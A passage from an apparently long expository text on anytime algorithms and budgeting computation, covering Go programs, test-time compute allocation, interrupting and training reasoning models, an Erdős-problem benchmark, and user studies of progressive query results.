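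Suppose the quality of each module's result after t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt), with λ = 2 for the diagnosis and 0.5 for the therapy, and the quality of the final result is the product of the two. If the user allows four minutes, an equal split gives a quality of 0.621. The best split, 1.27 minutes for the diagnosis and 2.73 for the therapy, gives 0.686, just over 10% higher.

How time is divided matters less if the tasks are independent, because a poor result on one doesn't spoil the other. The next table uses the same two rates for an easy and a hard delivery round and adds their qualities.

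| Total (minutes) | Best split, easy and hard | Equal split gives | Best split gives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.511 | 0.632 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.853 | 0.894 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.95 and 1.05 | 1.258 | 1.259 | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.35 and 2.65 | 1.614 | 1.667 | 3.3% |
| 8 | 2.15 and 5.85 | 1.864 | 1.933 | 3.7% |

With four minutes in total, an equal split would need about half a minute more to match the best split. Whether the hard round should get more or less time than the easy one depends on the total. If the total is very short, the hard round would gain so little that the easy round should get all the time.

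The planner also has to find out which round is hard. With four minutes, it can run each round for half a minute, compare their progress and still reach the best split, since both rounds need more than that. The same test would use up a one-minute allowance.

### Dividing a game clock

In the simplest form of tournament play, each player has a fixed time for the whole game and loses if they exceed it. A program decides how long to spend on each move within that limit.

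Huang, Coulom and Lin, in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go*, tested ways of dividing a fixed amount of time among moves with their program Erica. It had 40 seconds per game on the full 19×19 board against GNU Go, which had no limit. The simplest rule gives each move the remaining time divided by a constant. With a constant of 20, Erica used nearly two-thirds of its time on its first twenty moves and won 13.4% of games. With a constant of 80, it won 43.2%, although it used 27 seconds per game instead of 36. The win rate rose to 60% when Erica shifted time towards the middle of the game and searched longer when it was behind or when the evidence for the best move was unstable.

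Erica used 27.5 seconds per game at that setting. When it ran 1,000 simulations for every move, it won about as often (61%) but needed 46.3 seconds, more than the clock allowed. Each win rate comes from 500 games and has a margin of about two percentage points. The researchers picked the best of many settings, which probably inflates the result somewhat, but not enough to explain a 17-point rise. Thinking during the opponent's turn raised the best win rate to 67.4%, but it did so by adding computing time rather than dividing it better.

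Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested a rule that shows how stopping a search interacts with dividing the total time. Suppose a program has planned 800 simulations for a move. After 600, its leading move has 350 and the runner-up has 120. Even if the runner-up got all the remaining 200, it couldn't catch up, so the program can stop without changing its choice. Baier and Winands tried several versions of the rule in the Go program Orego, which played GNU Go on a 13×13 board with 30 seconds per game.

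| How Orego divided its time | Games won |
|---|---|
| The same time for every move | 27.6% |
| Remaining time divided by expected remaining moves | 25.5% |
| As above, but stopping when the runner-up can't catch up | 25.3% |
| As above, with longer planned searches to use up the savings | 36.7% |
| As above, but stopping when the runner-up is merely unlikely to catch up | 39.1% |

Stopping searches early did not by itself improve Orego's play, because the time saved went mostly to late moves, where it was of little use. It helped only when the program planned longer searches from the start, expecting to cut many of them short. Baier and Winands also gave Orego the same time for every move and increased that time until it won about as often as with the best rule. It then needed 49 seconds per game, 63% more than with that rule.

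Nearly half of this gain, from 25.5% to 39.1% of games won, doesn't require any decisions during the search. Orego won 32.0% of games when it made every planned search two and a half times as long, a schedule that shifts time towards the opening and that a person could have set before the game.

The benefit also varies by game. Against an opponent that divided the remaining time by the expected number of moves, the best rule won 65.0% of games in Connect-4, 58.2% in Breakthrough and 54.8% in Othello.

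Stronger programs have used similar methods. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) reports that AlphaGo, the program that played Lee Sedol, won 66.5% of games with a tuned time formula against a version that always took 30 seconds per move. The formula gave the most time to moves around move 150. The tuned version may have had more computing time as well as a better division of it, because a player who takes 30 seconds per move needs 240 moves of its own to use up a two-hour clock, and few games last that long. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes an engine that moves at once if it has only one legal move, halves its thinking time in easy positions and extends it in critical ones.

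### Dividing attempts among questions

The same problem arises when someone puts many questions to a language model and can afford only a certain number of attempts. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) states it formally. For n questions and a total budget B, choose the amounts c₁, …, cₙ that maximize the average score, subject to

c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B

The usual practice is to give every question the same number of attempts. If a model answers a question correctly with probability γ on each independent attempt, and a checker can recognize a correct answer, then k failed attempts can still be followed by a success. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the value of planning one more attempt after the first k as

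(1 − γ)^k γ

This is the probability that the first k attempts all fail and the next one succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | Value of 1st attempt | Value of 5th attempt | Value of 21st attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.0001 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A fifth attempt helps most on a moderately hard question, because an easy question almost certainly has a correct answer by then, and the hardest questions are still very unlikely to get one. As the number of attempts grows, the questions that benefit most from another attempt become harder.

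Suppose 24 attempts are to be divided among three questions, with success rates per attempt of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.001. Equal shares of eight give an expected 1.84 correct answers. The best division is 3, 21 and 0, which gives 1.99. Giving harder questions more attempts, in shares of 4, 8 and 12, gives only 1.84. If divided as well as possible, 11 attempts would match the result of 24 divided equally.

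*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) finds the same pattern in samples of mathematics, programming and formal proofs. It compares rules for dividing computation by how much they achieve of the gain that a division with perfect knowledge would have over equal shares. The best published rule that gives harder questions more computation achieves half or more of this gain on benchmarks that the model mostly solves. On hard benchmarks it achieves at most 13%, even when given the true success rates.

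In practice nobody knows those rates in advance. Bae finds that the gain over equal shares disappears unless predictions of difficulty have a rank correlation with true difficulty of at least about 0.3 to 0.55, depending on the policy. Predictions that take little compute, made from the text of a question, barely reach that threshold for the weakest models. The checker also has to be reliable. If a model is right 1% of the time and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, about two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong, and extra attempts mostly add to the wrong ones.

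*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that needs no separately trained predictor of difficulty. Across five open-weight models and five reasoning tasks, the method did better on average than dividing the same total equally among questions. Most of the improvement came at small budgets (about four to eight attempts per question), probably because with many attempts each, most of the solvable questions already have a correct answer.

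For delivery tours, an extra attempt can also shorten a tour that is already acceptable. Bae (2026) studies this case with neural networks that construct routes in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay*, and finds that the gain from dividing computation unequally depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty. A firm whose six rounds are much alike would have little reason to do so.

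These methods use a separate program to divide the budget. Language models seem to be poor at dividing it themselves. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave reasoning models an exam with one token budget for all the questions, which varied in difficulty and point value. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, spent too many tokens on the early ones and took little account of the points. Asking them to plan first spread the tokens more evenly, but didn't direct them to the questions worth most.

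### What an outside limit leaves to the tool

A program can make all of these gains within a total that someone else has set. In Baier and Winands's Go games, dividing the time well was worth as much as 63% more computing time, and the program could not change its total. These experiments therefore support the reply to Gwern's case for agents.

But those gains came from the program directing its own computation, as Gwern's argument predicts. Within its 30 seconds, Orego decided dozens of times per game when to stop computing a move. If an outsider had also fixed the time for each move, Orego would have won 27.6% of its games instead of 39.1%. Limiting the total therefore gives much weaker control than limiting each task, even though the program uses the same amount of computing under both.

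The exam results suggest that a short program with a published rule can divide the budget, separately from the part of the system that solves the problems. A user can read that rule and has good reason to change it, because the division that is best on average may not be the one she wants. It gives no attempts to the nearly hopeless question, which may be the only one she couldn't have answered herself, and with half a minute to plan two rounds, it leaves one driver without a plan. She could give each task a weight or a guaranteed minimum. With four minutes for the two rounds, even equal shares would lower the combined quality by only about 3%.

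## Experiments on interrupting and budgeting reasoning models

A user can also limit how long a language model works on a single question. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes computing time, so the length of the reasoning roughly measures how long the model has run.

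Stopping the model partway through its reasoning resembles an interruption. The software halts the text, adds a marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model write an answer from the reasoning so far. The delivery planner keeps its best tour in memory, but a reasoning model may have only a half-finished argument and has to compose an answer after the stop. Telling the model its limit before the run, such as 2,000 tokens, resembles a contract, because the model can use a shorter argument from the start. However, a language model may write past the limit in its instructions, while a contract algorithm finishes on time by design.

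### Stopping without notice

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of interruption in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* Their main experiments used the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition (AIME) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The programming problems took GPT-OSS more than six minutes each on average. The researchers couldn't test commercial models in the same way because the companies' interfaces don't let outsiders stop the reasoning and add text to it.

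For each problem, the researchers first let the model finish. They then cut off the same reasoning after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and had the model answer. In one version, the software only closed the reasoning. In a stricter version, it also began the answer in the required format, so the model had to fill in a result immediately.

The models behaved much like anytime algorithms, in that accuracy generally rose with the share of the reasoning they had completed. There were exceptions, including coding runs in which a late interruption gave slightly better results than no interruption. Whether the cut fell mid-sentence or at the end of a paragraph made little difference, at least for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The toolkit described earlier had to protect each step of quicksort from interruption, but a language model can apparently continue from a broken sentence.

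A real user doesn't know when a run is 30% complete. If she stops every run after two minutes, the model may be nearly finished with an easy question but barely started on a hard one. Wu and colleagues therefore also grouped their AIME results by how much the model wrote without interruption, which they took as a sign of difficulty. Interruption had almost no effect on the problems with the shortest reasoning. On those with the longest, accuracy was low even without interruption, so stopping early could not lower it much. When the model was stopped mattered mainly for problems in between.

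### Reasoning that continues in the answer

When stopped early on a hard problem, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*, and it made some answers up to ten times as long as they would have been after full reasoning. Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. A user who stops the reasoning 30% of the way through expects to save 7,000 tokens. If the answer grows to 5,000 tokens, she saves only 2,500, and the model writes 5,000 of the 8,000 total tokens after she presses stop.

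Leakage also distorts performance profiles. A chart of accuracy against reasoning tokens usually leaves out the length of the answer, assuming it is short and constant. If the model does much of its reasoning in the answer, the early part of the curve is too high.

The stricter interruption made answers to mathematics problems shorter but less accurate. It had little effect on programming, where the models often continued their reasoning in code comments. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered at once and then kept writing. When asked for a woman's age, it answered 12, then wrote an explanation that arrived at 24.

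### Asking a model to hurry

To test soft interrupts, Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, stating that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS then wrote less, while Magistral hardly changed. Accuracy stayed about the same as with full reasoning on the easier tasks but fell by up to 30% on AIME and the programming problems.

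Most of the loss came from runs in which the model stopped reasoning almost immediately. Wu and colleagues call this *panic* and count it whenever a model uses less than 1% of its remaining space for text after the request. The rates for GPT-OSS-20B were:

| Share of reasoning completed before the request | Panic on AIME | Panic on programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
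| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The 1% threshold is arbitrary, but it matched the researchers' own judgement in 90% of the 50 cases they checked, and thresholds between 0.5% and 2% gave similar rates. GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the smaller version, in 52.8% of runs compared with 30.7%.

One example involves a lottery problem. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of those wins the grand prize. The chance of the grand prize, given any prize, is therefore 1 in 115. After being asked to hurry, the model repeated the correct counts but then wrote 1 in 105, an error that a brief check would have caught.

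The mathematics of soft deadlines assumes that a system uses its grace period. When a user asks a model to hurry, however, the model decides when to stop, and these models often decided badly. A user who can spare two more minutes may therefore do better to let the model work for that time and then stop it than to ask it to hurry now. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues did not compare the two options at equal length.

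### Changing the task during a run

Users also interrupt because the task has changed. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues altered each problem, then restored the original by sending a correction during the run. One AIME problem, for example, is to count certain paths across an 8-by-8 grid. They first gave the model an 18-by-18 grid and told it partway through that the grid should be smaller.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In roughly 80% of the errors at the 30% point, the model expressed doubt about the correction or carried on with the old problem, even though it had been instructed to expect updates. This is a more basic loss of control than a badly timed stop, because the program keeps working on something other than what the user asked for.

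Adding a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had verified the update solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on AIME. With this sentence, GPT-OSS needed at most 110% of its usual reasoning for the programming problems, even after a late correction. Starting over at the 90% point would have taken 190%. But nothing in the set-up had verified the update. All the test corrections were genuine, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would also accept a false correction with the same sentence.

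### Measuring a profile by cutting text short

Cutting off the reasoning in the same way can produce a performance profile. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) had seven language models reason through trip-planning tasks, AIME problems and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They truncated each piece of reasoning at every 100 tokens up to 800 for the trips, and at several points between 200 and 1,600 tokens for the other tasks, and had the model answer from each truncated text. They measured quality as the share of the traveller's constraints that the plan satisfied for trips, and as the share of correct answers for the other tasks.

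The next table compares average quality over all checkpoints with quality at the largest budget, for four of the models with ordinary prompts.

| Model | Trips: average, then final | AIME: average, then final | GPQA: average, then final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 66.8, 74.7 | 11.1, 24.0 | 63.5, 69.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 37.9, 36.7 | 43.9, 32.0 | 51.5, 44.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.2, 69.4 | 4.3, 2.8 | 57.7, 50.9 |
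| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.6, 71.5 | 23.6, 17.1 | 46.4, 39.3 |

The final score was below the average in 11 of the 21 combinations of model and task, so in each of these at least one earlier checkpoint must have beaten it. Quality was therefore often not monotone, even averaged over many questions. Leakage is one possible reason. A model with only 200 tokens of reasoning may work the problem out again in its answer, which would raise its early scores.

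Zhang and colleagues summarize each profile with the Anytime Index, which is the area under the curve of quality against tokens, divided by the area for a model that had the highest possible quality throughout. At each checkpoint, however, they use the best score so far instead of the current one. If accuracy is 40%, 60%, 50% and 30% at four equally spaced checkpoints, the index uses 40%, 60%, 60% and 60%. This gives an index of 57%, while the actual scores would give 48%. GPT-oss-120B has an index of 54.4% on AIME, where its average accuracy was 43.9%.

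For trips, a user could achieve the best score so far, because a short program can count how many constraints each plan satisfies and keep the best plan. For AIME and GPQA, she would have to know which answer was right, so the index overstates what she can get from a model whose answers sometimes get worse. The best she can do there is to use the average profile to set a limit near its peak.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning within each budget. They collected good and bad pieces of reasoning of equal length from the same model and included them in the prompt as examples. This raised the index of all seven models by 1.1 to 11.1 points, averaged over the three tasks. GPT-oss-120B gained the most, largely because its average score on trip planning doubled, though its average on AIME fell slightly.

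These gains don't require the model to control when it stops, but they take some extra computing. The prompt for a trip contains eight pairs of examples totaling up to 7,200 tokens, which the model has to read before writing at most 800 tokens of reasoning. Reading takes less computing per token than writing, but the index counts only the reasoning.

### Training for a limit that nobody announces

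The models in these tests had mostly learned to reason without interruptions. Developers typically let a model finish, check the answer and reward the model if it is right, so nothing encourages it to have a usable result halfway through. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, changed the reward. Their method, AnytimeReasoner, cuts each piece of reasoning off at several budgets b₁, …, bₘ, has the model answer at each one, and trains it to maximize the average of

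Σⱼ Pⱼ r(x, z≤bⱼ)

Here x is the question, z≤bⱼ is the reasoning up to budget bⱼ, r is the expected score of an answer based on that reasoning, and Pⱼ is the weight given to that budget. The model is never told which budget will apply, so the result is an interruptible algorithm. The weights act like a probability distribution over stopping times.

The experiments used budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table gives the reward for three possible runs. The rising weights are proportional to the budget, so they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

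| When the model can answer correctly | Usual reward | Equal weights | Rising weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4,000 tokens onwards | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Only at 8,000 tokens | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| At 2,000 and 4,000, but not later | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The usual reward is the same for the first two runs, although a user who might stop early would much prefer the first. Compared with equal weights, rising weights put less emphasis on early answers and more on the final result.

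The extra answers also make it easier to tell which parts of the reasoning were useful. Under the usual reward, every token in a successful run gets the same credit. AnytimeReasoner credits a token only with the scores at later checkpoints, so tokens written just before the first correct answer get more credit than padding written after it. To reduce noise, the method compares these scores with an expected score. Early in a run, the expected score is based mainly on other attempts at the same question. Later, it depends more on the run's own scores at earlier checkpoints.

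Qi and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it at 32 budgets from 0 to 8,000 tokens. At every budget, it beat a model trained with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final answer. Training took less than 10% longer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the largest gain in accuracy averaged over the four budgets was about five percentage points. Its accuracy at 8,000 tokens was also usually higher than with GRPO, but varied a lot during training.

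The new objective explains only part of the improvement. Qi and colleagues trained a version that put all the weight on the 8,000-token budget, and it still beat GRPO at every budget. This version kept the better noise reduction and had practised writing answers from unfinished reasoning at all four lengths. Adding only that practice to GRPO clearly raised accuracy after early stops. A model stopped early may therefore give a poor answer even after reaching a useful intermediate result, because it has never had to answer at that point.

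AnytimeReasoner also avoids the extra computation of restarting with longer and longer contracts, because a user who isn't satisfied can let the same run continue. But it lacks the worst-case guarantee that repeated runs provide. Training maximizes an average over questions and budgets, so the model can still do badly on a particular question at a particular moment.

### What a model gains from knowing its limit

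In *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026) build on this work but give the model its token limit, which makes it a contract algorithm. They feed the limit into the network as a number that it can use at every step. During training, they lower the typical limit for a group of problems as the model gets better at them. They train the model most often on problems that it solves about half the time, since it has most to learn from them.

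They compared the methods on the MATH benchmark, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Token limit | GRPO | AnytimeReasoner (limit unknown) | New method (limit known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| 1,024 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 61.5 |
| 2,048 | 62.4 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| 4,096 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 |

AnytimeReasoner always does better than the new method does with half as many tokens. For example, it reaches 58.2% with 1,024 tokens, while the new method reaches 52.7% with 512. In this comparison, AnytimeReasoner therefore needs less than twice as much computing to make up for not knowing the limit, whereas repeated runs need four times as much in the worst case.

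Even this may overstate the disadvantage, because the new method also differs in other ways. Its total gain at 1,024 tokens was 3.3 points. Telling the model its limit and training the reasoning and the answer together added 1.6 points, the adjustable limits added 0.6, and changes to the reward and the noise reduction added the rest.

These results need independent confirmation. The paper's headline improvement, 8.3 points on AIME, amounts to two more correct answers out of 24. The text also contradicts the paper's tables in places. For example, Rahman and colleagues write that 61.5% accuracy surpasses 62.4%.

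### Keeping to a stated length

In these comparisons, the software cuts off the reasoning at the limit, so the accuracies don't show whether the model would have stopped by itself. There is less evidence on that, and it is discouraging. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models exceeded limits on the number of reasoning steps. In their own tests, Magistral barely shortened its text after the request to hurry. When the request came at the 90% point, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens discussing the request.

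Developers can also train a model to write less by reducing its reward for long answers. Qi and colleagues tried two such penalties, which shortened the reasoning but also lowered accuracy and made training unstable. AnytimeReasoner shortened reasoning without a penalty, because a model that finds the answer sooner scores at more checkpoints.

A user who needs a firm limit should therefore have the software enforce it, on the answer as well as the reasoning. Qi and colleagues allow 128 tokens for the answer, which leaves little room for reasoning to leak into it. A model not trained to give short answers might run out of tokens before it gives a result.

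### A fixed price for unsolved problems

The largest budgets in these experiments were for research mathematics. Epoch AI, an organization that measures progress in AI, assembled 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

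A formal proof is perfectly recognizable, since a checker accepts or rejects it. But this benchmark gives no credit for half a proof, so each attempt resembles the all-or-nothing planner. Stopping at the moment of success was valuable for that planner but is worth almost nothing here. Nearly all the attempts failed and ran to the limit, so the two successes left only $135 unspent out of a possible $20,400. It matters more to decide when to give up, which a Lean checker can't help with.

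The results also varied between attempts. In further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI changed the set-up and allowed larger budgets. The model solved one problem in all six attempts, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271. A user who set a limit of $100 would have got a proof in two of those six attempts. The model solved two other problems in only one attempt out of three.

Across all attempts, the model solved five problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reaching these solutions cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is about eleven times the cost for two and a half times the solutions, but the difference can't be attributed to larger budgets alone, because the comparison also includes repeated attempts and different set-ups, and the number of attempts varied from problem to problem. Epoch AI warns that the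 extra attempts are not a benchmark score.

The histories of the three additional problems illustrate the difficulty:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All of these solutions cost more than the intended limit of $300, but only problem 571 needed more than the benchmark run had actually allowed. OpenAI had not published the model's prices when the run took place, so Epoch AI measured its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. The failed attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572 each. The $405 solution to problem 1 came from the same run, and Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded it because it exceeded the intended limit. The failed attempt at problem 548 cost more than the later attempt that solved it for $363, so the later success came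 from chance or a change in the set-up, not from a larger budget.

The pricing error also affected the model's behaviour. GPT-6 Astra had a tool that reported how much of its budget was left. When it had really spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining. The model paced its work accordingly, so it was in effect working to a contract with nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the results by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, but they acknowledge that the model might have worked differently with the correct figure.

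Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) benchmark page reports that by October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. At least twelve of the problems on which GPT-6 Astra had spent its whole budget were therefore solvable. The model might still have failed on them with a larger budget, and at $300 the checker had returned the same result for them as for the 51 problems that remained open.

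## Studies of people who decide when to stop

Researchers have given people a stop button for database queries that display an improving estimate and its margin of error as they run, and have recorded when people stop and how often they are wrong. These queries test human judgement better than proofs do, because a half-finished proof gives the user little help in deciding whether to continue.

### A query that shows its estimate

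Suppose the dispatcher wants to know how long drivers spend at the door on average, and the firm has four million delivery records. A conventional database reads them all before it displays anything. In *Online Aggregation*, Hellerstein, Haas and Wang (1997) called this approach archaic and proposed an interface that lets users watch the estimate develop and control the query while it runs.

The system reads the records in random order, so the ones it has read are a fair sample of the whole table. After n records, it displays their average and a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true average in 95% of samples. The interval extends on either side of the average by a margin of about

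1.96 · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the times vary. If s is 10 minutes and the system reads 100 records a second, the margin is 1.96 minutes after one second, 0.98 after four and 0.49 after sixteen. Each halving takes four times as many records. Reading the whole table would take eleven hours, and few dispatchers need an average that exact.

The random order is essential. If the table stored deliveries by district, the first few seconds would cover only a few streets, and the interval could be narrow but far from the true average.

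Fashing and President's lecture slides, *Online Aggregation*, show a query for the average grade on a course. With 14% of the records read, the average is 2.63 and the margin of error is 0.065. Halving that margin would take about 39% of the records. The square-root rule gives 56% because it does not account for the shrinking number of unread records, which are the only ones that can still change the average.

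*Ripple Joins for Online Aggregation* (Haas and Hellerstein, 1999) presents a way to run such queries over several tables at once. Ripple joins minimize the time until the estimate is acceptably precise, whereas conventional methods for combining tables minimize the time until the query finishes. Getting a precise estimate sooner is useful only if someone is going to stop the query early.

### Leaving before the end

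In *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (2016), Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues asked 24 students to explore data on cars, wines and the US census for up to 12 minutes each and report aloud anything interesting they found. Each student used three versions of the software. One displayed each complete chart immediately. Another displayed each chart only after a delay of 6 or 12 seconds. The progressive version displayed a rough chart immediately and refined it in steps over the same delay.

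| | Immediate | Progressive | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights per minute | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Share of all possible charts viewed per minute | 1.55% | 1.31% | 0.85% |
| Selections made within charts per minute | 4.64 | 2.11 | 1.19 |
| Computations that ran to the end | 100% | 46% | 56% |

An insight was any observation about the data, for example that France produces more wines than the United States. The progressive version recovered about 70% of the insights lost to the delay, although its final charts took just as long to appear. Users left more than half of its charts unfinished.

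Zgraggen and colleagues did not check whether the insights were true, so the study doesn't show that participants were right to stop when they did. Some participants were careful. One waited because the error bar stretched across the whole graph, and others held back while a chart was still changing a lot. But a student who read too much into rough charts would also have scored well on insights per minute.

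In the delayed version too, students abandoned 44% of the computations before seeing any result, presumably because they had changed their minds about what to ask. A stop button is also useful for this, and it saves more time the earlier a user can see that she has asked the wrong question. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2012 that users of conventional systems often discovered a mistaken query only after waiting minutes or hours for the result. A monitor that tracks only the quality of the estimate would let a mistaken query continue as long as the estimate kept improving.

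### Were they right to stop?

In *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Progressive Visualization*, Procopio, Mosca and colleagues checked participants' answers. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them bar charts of sales or flights that updated once a second. Participants pressed start, pressed stop when they felt ready, and then typed an answer. The charts settled after 120 seconds, but participants didn't know this in advance and all of them stopped sooner.

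Over the four main experiments, participants stopped after 14 seconds on average. They misidentified the highest or lowest bar 9.8% of the time. Their answers were off by an average of 11% to 14% when they had to read off a value or combine two.

Stopping this early was probably sensible. A correct answer earned a bonus of 25 cents. Staying for the remaining 106 seconds could at most have eliminated the 9.8% error rate, which was worth about 2.5 cents per question, or 83 cents an hour. Anyone who valued their time at more than that was right to leave before the end. We can't tell from this calculation whether 14 seconds was better than 10 or 30, but participants who watched for longer gave more accurate answers.

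The first experiment, with 352 participants, tested whether people cope with a jumpy display. The bars fluctuated by 5% to 20% around their true values, and the margins of error fluctuated too. Neither made participants' answers detectably less accurate. Procopio and colleagues suggest that participants largely ignored the margins and mentally averaged the positions of the bars over time.

This result may not carry over to real queries, because the researchers generated the fluctuations artificially. Each update showed a fresh value within 20% of the truth, while the displayed margin started at 80% and was still around 70% when most people stopped. Ignoring the exaggerated margin and averaging many independent values were therefore both good strategies. In online aggregation, however, each new estimate includes all the earlier records. A user who averages all the estimates shown gets a result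 only as precise as the latest estimate would be with half as many records.

### Stopping on a false pattern

In the second experiment, with 216 participants, the chart showed a misleading pattern for five seconds. The pattern appeared at the start, after 5, 10 or 15 seconds, or not at all, depending on the group. Error rates reached 40% to 50% in some cases. An early pattern did more harm than a late one and also lowered participants' confidence on two of the three tasks. Some participants seem to have sensed that something was wrong but still stopped too soon.

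At an error rate of 45%, waiting for the whole run would have been worth about $3.80 an hour, which might still not have tempted everyone. But the pattern lasted only five seconds. If ten more seconds had brought the error rate back to 10%, waiting that long would have earned participants almost 9 cents, or over $30 an hour. These participants needed to know that this was a bad moment to stop, but they did not need to wait for the end of the run.

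False patterns also occur in real systems. An unusual record can distort a small sample, and a database that stores similar records together may return them together. Procopio and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysts who stopped a query early believed they had found patterns that were not in the full data.

The remaining two experiments let participants divide the computing among the bars as well as stop it. Buttons under each bar could speed up its sampling or switch it off. When a question was about a single bar, the best choice was to switch off the others. When it was about the lowest of all the bars, the best choice was to leave the controls alone, but participants used them in 45% of those trials. The experiment found no loss of accuracy from poor settings, but it had only 33 participants.

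The fourth experiment had 133 participants and asked only questions for which the controls were best left alone. Participants who used the controls took about 23 seconds, compared with 10 for those who didn't. They answered correctly 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who like to adjust things may be slower in general, so the controls might not have caused the delay. Still, the experiment offers little evidence that users benefit from dividing the computing themselves when the tool's default is already right.

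### Why watching makes an interval less reliable

Even with random sampling and a correct formula, a user can mislead herself by choosing when to stop. Suppose the dispatcher asks whether drivers take longer at the door in the north of the city than in the south, when there is actually no difference. She watches the 95% interval for the difference on the screen, stops as soon as it excludes zero, and wrongly concludes that one district is slower.

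A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time at any single sample size chosen in advance. But each update gives the interval another chance to miss, and the user stops at the first miss. The table covers the case where updates come after equal batches of records and the dataset is too large to process in full.

| Number of updates she watches | Chance of a false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
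| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Ten independent intervals would give a 40% chance of at least one miss. The chance is lower for ten updates because successive estimates share most of their data, but it keeps rising with each update, and with unlimited data she would be certain to reach a false conclusion eventually. The same problem arises in clinical trials that can stop early, so their statisticians use stricter thresholds at each interim analysis.

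The danger depends on why she stops. If she stops because the driver has arrived, and his arrival is unrelated to the estimate, the interval is still wrong only 5% of the time. Stopping when the margin falls below half a minute is also fairly safe if the times are well behaved, because the margin then depends mainly on the number of records.

Stopping when the interval is narrow is not safe if rare records matter. Suppose 99% of deliveries take exactly 5 minutes and 1% take 100, so the true average is 5.95. After 100 records, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no long delivery. The screen then shows an average of 5 minutes with a margin of zero, and a user waiting for a narrow interval will stop too early. The chance of missing every long delivery falls to 5% only after about 300 records.

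The tour planner avoids this trap, because it displays exact lengths and not estimates.

### Intervals that hold whenever someone stops

The designers of online aggregation knew that an interval could be too narrow. *Online Aggregation 10-Year Feedback* (Hellerstein, Haas and Wang, 2007) lists two kinds of interval. One relies on the approximation behind the formula above. The other uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size and requires only that the values have known limits. If no delivery takes more than 120 minutes, the Hoeffding margin after sixteen seconds is 4.1 minutes instead of 0.49. In practice, this wider interval would protect the dispatcher from most false conclusions in the example, but its guarantee applies only to a single sample size chosen in advance.

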